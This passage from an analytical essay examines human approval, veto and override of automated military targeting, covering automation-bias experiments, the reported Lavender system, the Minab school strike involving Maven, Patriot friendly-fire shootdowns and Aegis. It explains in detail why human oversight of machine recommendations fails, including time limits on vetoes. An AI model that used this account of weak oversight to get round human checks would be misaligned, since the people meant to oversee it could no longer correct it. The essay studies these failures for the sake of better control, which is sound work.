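| Reversed the choice to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
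| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure for the second experiment is worse than chance because participants were usually right at first, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. Someone who started with 65% accuracy and gave way whenever the robot disagreed would be right in about 35% of those cases.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's own summary, reports that first choices were right about 70% of the time and final choices about 50%. These figures can make the overall loss of accuracy look larger than it was, because accuracy fell to about 50% only in the half of the trials where the robot disagreed. In the other half, almost everyone kept their first answer. If first answers were about equally accurate in both halves, the loss over all trials was roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

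Making the robot more humanlike made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants sat with a life-sized humanoid that moved its face and gestured, while others saw it projected on a screen, and the two groups gave way equally often. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. Participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with the same machine when it displayed its verdicts as text. The slightly lower figure for text was statistically significant, but participants still changed most of their answers after seeing only a text label, so a red box would probably have the same effect.

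When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds mostly if they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who changed their minds had an average initial confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who didn't. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not just to conform. When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement contained no information.

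Deferring to a partner who seems more capable can be reasonable for someone who is unsure. These participants had unlimited time to answer, had the final say and weren't punished for refusing. But they lacked evidence, because they could no longer see the marked pictures and nobody told them how often the robot was right. The experiments therefore show fairly cleanly how approval fails when the approver can't check anything.

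These results are a weaker guide to how often soldiers would give way. The participants weren't selected for military training, and no lives were at stake. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task bears no resemblance to real military target identification and wasn't particularly stressful. A real operator would also have some experience of the system, and would probably become suspicious of one that contradicted them half the time.

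In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. People may therefore resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire, which would protect civilians more than it would protect soldiers facing a real enemy.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined whether knowing about AI changes how much people rely on it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

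After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten partly hidden aircraft in 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Their background index combined knowledge, experience and familiarity, which measured how much people had heard about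 AI from friends, the news and elsewhere. As familiarity alone increased, the rate rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%, so the people who had heard the most about AI still deferred slightly more than those who had heard nothing.

These rates show only how willing people were to defer. The measure counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong, so the experts' 16% could reflect a good deal of sound advice that they ignored. The participants were also bad at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right. Guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing does no worse by following random advice.

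In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

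Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the young people from the general survey changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets responded as approvers should, since evidence about an adviser's quality should affect how much they rely on its advice.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from military education. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Cadets are also students and may behave differently from tired sergeants on a night shift.

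The study's finding on aversion needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the total seems too large for that. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received AI advice about 524 times, whether or not it contradicted them. The analysis contains 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which cadets were right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. Counting these rounds as rejections of correct advice would greatly inflate the figure for aversion.

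The cadets' 8.3% may not be directly comparable with the rates in the drone experiments. Holbrook and colleagues calculated their rates from disagreements alone, whereas the 8.3% seems to include rounds in which a cadet and the AI made the same mistake. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, they gave way in about one in nine disagreements where the AI was wrong. That is still far below the 58% and 67% in the drone task. Training may explain some of the difference, but the cadets could also check the aircraft against a guide, while the people in the drone task had only their memory of a picture.

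People may trust a robot's information but not its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants who received moral advice from a robot often questioned its right to give any. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". That distrust wouldn't protect the farmer, because a red box looks like intelligence rather than moral advice. The operator may never notice that accepting the label also settles most of the moral question.

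### Ways to make operators defer less

Having people decide before they see the advice is not a sufficient remedy when they have nothing to support their answer. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments answered first, and in the drone experiments most of them changed their answer when the advice contradicted it. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat.

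Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as a compulsory pause for deliberation before the advice appears, or advice that appears only on request. They didn't test either one on decisions to kill. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who used similar measures to reduce overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. An army could use the pause when planning a strike on a building days ahead. At a checkpoint where the operator has 20 seconds, the pause would use up time they need for checking.

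Evidence for showing uncertainty is mixed. In the nine-country survey, telling participants that an AI had been extensively tested, rather than that it was still in testing, raised the rate of changed answers by less than 2 percentage points. The cadets responded much more strongly. But these labels described the adviser in general, not its confidence about a particular aircraft. A score for each vehicle would give the operator more useful information if it was still accurate on that road. In the dry season, when dust raises the scores of farmers' pickups, a displayed score of 0.95 could make the operator more likely to accept a wrong box.

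Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti cited by Kahn and colleagues. The most effective designs in the review made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A useful explanation for the checkpoint operator would name something to check with the soldiers at the barrier, such as "armed men in the truck bed". A coloured map of the pixels that raised the score looks scientific but gives the operator almost nothing to check.

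The most promising approach is probably to consult a second source that hasn't seen the recommendation. The soldier at the barrier could report what is in the pickup before hearing that the model has marked it as hostile. The army could then test this in exercises by inserting some false hostile markings and comparing how often operators approve those with how often they approve correct ones. If the two rates are nearly the same, the approval step isn't screening out the model's errors.

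### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Abraham reported that it marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 people.

According to allegations summarised in Longreads (2024), early in the war in Gaza the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said they would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*,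 the army knew that about 10% of the people the system marked were chosen in error, including some with only a loose connection to armed groups or none at all.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check something other than whether the target was male, because that check misses every man the system wrongly marked.

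The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian. It denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

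The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but they differ on the quality of approval partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Both descriptions of approval could be accurate if officers routinely broke the rules. The IDF's reply doesn't include how long analysts spent on a target or how many they refused, and anonymous testimony can't establish how common the 20-second check was. Records of the time spent on each target, refusals and errors discovered later would settle much of the dispute, but outsiders don't have them.

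An Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza "not feasible at all", according to a Middle East Eye report cited by The Conversation. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, officers may have been carrying out a policy on acceptable error, which a longer look at each name wouldn't have changed.

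*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, analyst fatigue and pressure to create or approve large numbers of targets. None of the experiments put participants under such pressure. Refusing a target makes more work for an officer who has to deliver a certain number by evening, because the officer must then find another.

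### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Casualty figures differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An earlier article in the same paper, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gives an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. As of late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation, so what outsiders know about the causes comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

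Those officials described a series of failures and missed opportunities. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry. In February the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The officials also cited cuts in civilian-protection staff and an overreliance on AI.

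The software was the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built to combine satellite images and other intelligence and help staff plan attacks. Maven lets far fewer people do the work. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that in Iran, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

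The reporting doesn't establish that Maven or Claude picked the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says so explicitly and reports that, according to the American commander in the region, people kept the final authority over what to attack. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, apparently relied on Maven to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

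If that account is correct, the approval of the Minab strike involved an error of omission, because the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the database entry was sound. Palantir denies that finding such faults was its responsibility. A person did approve the strike, but with little of what a real decision needs. The evidence in the targeting database came from an old classification, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average indicates the overall pace, not the time anyone spent on a single target, since many people worked in parallel.

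Independent evidence was easy to find. According to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly coloured walls. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone started vetting this building.

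Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence and look for reasons not to attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. A check against a public map could have caught this mistake, because the map didn't depend on the military database. If a check only compares military records with one another, it could fail to flag another school, and staff would have more reason than before to trust a screen that shows no warnings.

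## Vetoing: the machine acts unless a person stops it

Under on-the-loop supervision, an operator's silence counts as consent. If a checkpoint robot announces that it will fire on a pickup and the operator does nothing, the operator may have agreed, may still be deciding, or may be looking at another vehicle. The robot fires in each case, and an investigator who later reads the log can't tell why the operator didn't intervene.

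An unsure operator can't prevent an action by waiting, and has to stop a machine that may have a better record than they do. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp expect people to hesitate to step in for fear that their own judgment is wrong, and to hesitate more as the machines improve. They would excuse anyone whose decision to stop a weapon was justifiable at the time, however it turned out, but would hold a person responsible for an unfounded stop that made things worse. Unless wrongly failing to stop a weapon carried an equal penalty, this would give an unsure operator another reason to do nothing.

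### Getting the stop command to the gun

A veto works only if the operator can complete every step before the window closes:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + link delay ≤ veto window

Suppose the robot announces its target when the pickup is 300 metres from the barrier and fires when it is 150 metres away. The pickup is travelling at 15 metres a second, so the veto window is 10 seconds. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the announcement, 5 to work out what the vehicle is and who might be in it, 3 to decide and 1 to press stop. The radio link takes 1 more second to carry the command. The total is 13 seconds, so the gun has been firing for 3 seconds when the command arrives. A delay in the video would shorten the window, because the operator would learn of the announcement later.

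The army could add a loud alarm so that the operator notices sooner, or have the robot flag targets from farther away, where they are harder to identify. The easiest way to meet the deadline is to skip the 5 seconds the operator needs to understand what the target is. The other steps take 8 seconds, which fits the window, but the operator then decides based on a red box without considering the pickup it marks.

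All of these times are averages, and an average is a poor guide to whether a veto will arrive in time, because seconds to spare in one engagement can't make up for a late stop command in another. The table below shows invented response times that follow a bell curve around the same 13-second average. The spread is the standard deviation, so about two thirds of responses fall within that distance of the average.

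| Veto window | Stops in time, spread of 1 second | Stops in time, spread of 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1% | 23% |
| 15 seconds | 98% | 69% |
| 20 seconds | Almost 100% | 96% |

An army that measured only the average might choose a 15-second window and believe it had 2 seconds to spare. With a spread of 4 seconds, nearly a third of its operators' vetoes would come too late. For 99% to arrive in time, it would need a window of about 22 seconds, compared with just over 15 if the spread were 1 second.

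The bell curve probably underestimates how often responses are slow, because an operator who was looking at another screen may take half a minute. A strange vehicle also takes longer to understand than an ordinary one, and the model is more likely to misjudge it, so the vetoes that arrive late may include many of those that mattered most.

### When nobody responds

If the operator doesn't respond in time, the default decides the outcome. The following rule for choosing a default is an original calculation, not a published result. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right, M the loss from a missed valid engagement, and W the loss from a wrongful one. A system that acts has an expected loss of (1 − p)W, and a system that holds fire has an expected loss of pM. Acting by default is therefore better only when

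pM > (1 − p)W

About 28% of the vehicles the checkpoint robot flags are attackers. Firing by default is therefore better only if 0.28M is greater than 0.72W, meaning that letting an attacker through is more than about 2.6 times as bad as firing on a harmless vehicle. If the operator fails to respond to one flag in ten, about seven flags a month go unanswered, two for attackers and five for harmless vehicles. A robot that fires by default shoots at all seven vehicles, while one that holds fire lets the two attackers drive on to the barrier, where the soldiers may still be able to stop them.

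Some commanders would accept the ratio of 2.6, since a truck bomb can kill many more people than a burst of gunfire at a pickup. The rule requires them to state how many farmers they would risk, but it doesn't prove them wrong. If dust reduces the share of correct flags to 14%, the ratio rises to about 6.

The default also affects where engineers should set the model's threshold for flagging a target. If a person has to approve every shot, a low threshold does fairly little harm, because most false flags only waste the operator's time. If the army then changes the default to firing and keeps the same threshold, the robot will shoot at every falsely flagged target that no one vetoes in time.

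A ship under missile attack is very different. Suppose that losing the ship would be 100 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. Acting by default is better whenever p is above about 1%. Lecture slides on the Patriot air defence system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a similar ratio for a battery on land. A missile that got through could kill thousands, while a launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. But p depends on what is in the sky. If nobody is attacking and hundreds of airliners are passing, nearly every apparent missile may be a false alarm, and the same ship should hold fire.

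The rule assumes that people who respond decide equally well under both arrangements. If they decide better when the system needs their approval, that could outweigh the benefit of acting by default. The rule also assumes that whether a person responds is unrelated to whether the machine is right. At the checkpoint, an operator who runs out of time may have been puzzling over an odd vehicle, so the share of correct flags among the unanswered ones could be lower than 28%. In a mass missile attack, a crew may fail to respond because there are too many real missiles, which would make p higher than usual. The first effect would strengthen the case for holding fire by default at the checkpoint, and the second would strengthen the case for firing by default aboard the ship.

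### Consent and exception in experiments

Researchers who study people and automation call approval *management by consent* and supervision with a veto *management by exception*. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control. Twelve people used all three methods to control one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft in a search for targets. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for the others, but nobody told them which they had.

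Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. The effects on workload, trust and awareness of the situation varied with the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice. The performance result is direct evidence against the assumption that people decide equally well under either default, but it comes from a small group. Advice that is right 95% of the time is also far more accurate than the checkpoint robot's flags.

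Requiring consent doesn't ensure that people notice a problem. In a 2001 experiment by Olson and Sarter, 30 airline pilots flew eight simulated descents in which an instruction from air traffic control contained incompatible goals or the cockpit automation carried it out in an unsuitable way. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so approved actions they should have refused. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter didn't test management by exception, so the pilots might have done even worse with only a veto.

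In an earlier survey by Olson and Sarter, pilots generally preferred to give consent. They were more willing to accept management by exception when they were busy, time was short, and the task was not very important. These preferences conflict with the usual military argument for a veto, which applies to urgent, life-and-death tasks.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend management by consent for weapons except when there is almost no time to respond. They argue that it keeps the operator engaged, whereas a person who waits for exceptions tends to rely on the machine. This is a sensible reading of the research on automation, although they propose experiments rather than report any. Their recommendation also leaves the hardest engagements, those against very fast missiles, to management by exception, which they trust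 less.

### Attention during a long watch

To veto an action, a person must first notice that the machine is about to take it, and people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they keep watch. The classic experiment, run by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, grew out of concern about British airmen who searched radar screens for submarines. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

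Air defence crews have the same problem with much longer waits. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked how to get vigilance at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, quotes the question in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) and replies that sustained vigilance is an unrealistic demand. He adds that people who have been out of direct control are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take longer to regain control. A tired watcher will therefore probably need more time to notice the announcement and to understand it.

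The important moments are rare. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, about 60 Patriot fire units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is about one missile for every 200 days that a unit spent on watch. Simulated events can break the monotony, as Cowen and Williams suggest. An army could also use them to measure how long vetoes take at the end of a night shift, when the crew isn't expecting a test.

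### How Patriot came to have an automatic mode

The US Army first fielded the ground-based Patriot system in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted it for use against ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, displays the results as icons. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve an engagement (in the loop). In automatic mode, the crew only supervises (on the loop), though it can still abort an interceptor in flight. The computer classified tracks using written criteria instead of a trained model, but the crew was in much the same position as someone looking at a red box.

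Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects there could be mistaken for targets, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works lower down, where there are also friendly aircraft. In terms of the default rule, the Army took software from a setting where p and M were both very high and used it where p could be much lower.

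When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the known problems of supervising automation, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. By 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, the operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

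### The Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The system electronically challenged the track to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew launched in self-defence. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence.

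Accounts differ on how automatic the engagement was. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot was in "autonomous mode", which suggests that it fired by itself. But in the British summary, "autonomous" describes a battery working without its battalion headquarters. Because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

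The summary doesn't give the position of the mode switch, but it describes a crew that checked a classification and launched, which fits approval better than a missed veto. Hawley, however, writes that commanders changed procedures afterwards so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that it had been in that mode before. The Tornado is therefore a risky example of failed supervision, because people may instead have accepted a bad recommendation.

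Accounts also differ on how much time the crew had. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first appearance of the track and the point where the crew had to fire. A full minute would have given the operator in the 13-second example time for a check, but this crew had little to check against. The battery had a poor link to headquarters and had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had also failed without warning the aircraft's crew, probably because of a loss of power.

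The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. An operator who hesitated in semi-automatic mode would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, whereas in automatic mode the missile would have launched unless the operator stopped it.

The investigators could trace the wrong classification to particular criteria. The programmers had made these criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have.

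### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could select a target, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a form of approval to a system that otherwise fired by default.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted only to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

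The safeguard failed because the tactical director took "ready" to mean that the crews could fire if told to, but that control also removed the last obstacle to a shot the computer had already selected. A separate control, used only to approve an engagement, would have made that mistake much harder.

Accounts of the display differ here too. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to Hawley, the screen showed a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars, and the interceptor flew toward the supposed missile, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there. If all three groups were looking at the same false track, their agreement was hardly more reliable than one group's judgement.

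It is unclear how much time the crew had, although Hawley describes decision times against ballistic missiles as very short. Operators could still veto the engagement after the launch by aborting the interceptor. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and his objection is persuasive. Someone who has just given what they think is an order to get ready doesn't expect to have to stop a missile, and may take a while even to notice the launch.

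A third case involved no Patriot launch. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a crew left a battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the system misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it. The F-16 fired on the battery. According to the U.S. Army (2004), nobody was hurt. The system was nominally supervised, but it was operating out of the loop because the crew were away from the controls.

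### What the Patriot cases say about the default

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. If 9 engagements in 11 are right, p is 82%, and under the default rule, automatic fire would be better unless a wrongful engagement was more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed one. A missile might carry chemical weapons into a crowded base, so the automatic mode looks easy to defend.

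But that figure combines two kinds of recommendation. The units engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. The only track engaged as an anti-radiation missile was a Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate p for anti-radiation missiles, but the inquiry's criticism of the broad criteria suggests that p was low. A single default for every type of target can't allow for such differences, and Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

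The volume of air traffic also made errors more likely to matter. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles. The roughly 60 fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification would probably occur at least once.

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. The default was again to hold fire, but Hawley notes that permission would often come too late against a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the crews never faced this problem. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

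An early Army briefing on the lessons of the war called for "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice to keep Patriot off automatic. The phrase may also have meant batteries cut off from headquarters, as it did in the British inquiry. The remedies differ, because switching off automatic mode doesn't tell a crew where friendly aircraft are, and a better radio link doesn't give it more time to decide.

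The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control and a better shared picture of the airspace. The Army changed the software and procedures, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It also tested a new battalion-level fire coordination centre, because it no longer thought two people in a van could safely run engagements alone.

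In a 2006 test of the new arrangements, Hawley's team still saw frequent friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them. The test crews had also been poorly trained, so it is hard to tell how much the new design was to blame. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, which implies that a crew needs more than a stop button to supervise it.

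### Automatic modes at sea

Navy crews face the same choice of default, but they can limit automatic fire to a particular threat and period. The Aegis combat system connects a warship's radar to its missiles. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Aegis, like the Phalanx gun, can select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* explains that Aegis and Patriot, like Phalanx, have such modes because a salvo of missiles can be too much for people to handle.

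Paul Scharre describes the Aegis arrangement in *Army of None* (2018), after a visit to a Navy training centre. The crew writes rules in advance that set which kinds of track the system may engage and how much human action each kind requires. The captain could allow automatic fire at fast, low objects heading straight for the ship from a hostile coast, and still require a person's approval for everything else. A separate key can prevent any weapon from firing.

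This fits the default rule better than a single switch for all targets. A low, fast object from that direction is likely to be a missile, so p is high, and a hit on the ship would be a very large loss. The crew makes its main decision while there is still time to think, and the veto is only a backup. Wood (2026) argues more generally that limits set before use can give people control even over weapons they can't stop afterwards. On a ship, that control depends on whether the limits exclude airliners and friendly jets, including damaged jets whose identification equipment has failed.

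Human approval didn't prevent the cruiser USS Gettysburg from firing on friendly aircraft in December 2024. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a Navy investigation of the incident, in which the ship fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another. The ship's identification equipment and data link had been unreliable for weeks. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship had labelled the two jets "unknown".

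The account doesn't mention an automatic mode, so the case is not evidence against one. It is more useful for showing how long a stop order can take. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on the display at 11:25 p.m., and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles by 11:26. In the checkpoint example, one person noticed the problem and pressed stop, but on a warship several people may have to alert one another first, which makes the response slower and less predictable.

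A system can also change its default when conditions change. Cowen and Williams propose automation that warns operators when it has to compensate for a fault and hands back control in stages, instead of failing suddenly. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a related rule in the first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012: if a weapon couldn't complete an engagement as its operators intended, it was to stop or ask for more input before continuing. The weakness is that the system has to detect the problem first. On 2 April 2003, Patriot had a false track that looked like a missile, so such a rule would not have triggered a request for input.

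Crews also have to remember to turn off the automatic mode. During a missile attack, a captain has good reason to switch it on and let the system act unless someone stops it. Once the attack is over and airliners return, the mode is dangerous, and the people who have to turn it off may be tired after a very long watch.

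## Overriding: a person puts their own decision in place of the machine's

The word "override" covers several acts that carry different risks: a captain switching off an automatic mode, an operator stopping a single burst, or an operator firing on a truck that the model did not mark.

An operator can *hold fire* when the machine recommends firing, either by refusing approval or by vetoing the action. An operator can also *fire against advice* when the machine recommends holding fire or has marked nothing. Someone with enough authority can *change the machine's limits or goals*, for example by lowering the score required for a red box or by removing a building from the list of protected sites.

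At the checkpoint, 49 of the 68 vehicles the robot flags in a month are harmless, so an operator who held fire every time would be right in 72% of cases without knowing anything about the vehicles. Firing on an unmarked vehicle is much harder to justify, because only one of the 932 vehicles the robot leaves unmarked is hostile. To be right even half the time, the operator needs evidence 931 times as likely if the vehicle is hostile as if it is harmless. Gunfire from the cab would easily meet that standard, but a bad feeling about the driver wouldn't.

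An operator who wrongly holds fire may get another chance to shoot, but nobody can take back a burst. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop the gun but to require extra permission before anyone fires against the machine's advice. However, if a truck bomb is 20 seconds away and the operator's superior takes 30 seconds to answer, permission will come too late.

Changing the robot's threshold for flagging vehicles affects vehicles that nobody has seen yet. If a lower threshold raises the false-flag rate from 5% to 10%, the robot flags another 49 harmless vehicles a month. The commander should make that decision before the mission, when there is time to estimate the effect.

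### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the design of an *ethical governor*, software that checks each action a robot proposes before the weapon carries it out. It applies written prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and written obligations, which come from the rules for the particular mission and list what the robot must attack. The governor blocks a shot if it would break a prohibition or if no obligation requires it. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon and release point that should do the least collateral damage, and blocks the shot if the expected harm is still too great for the importance of the target.

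Arkin's group tried this in a simulation based on a real decision from 2006, when American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone identifies the fighters inside an area where it may attack, so an obligation to fire applies. But they are standing in a cemetery, which counts as protected cultural property, so the governor suppresses the shot and reports the reason.

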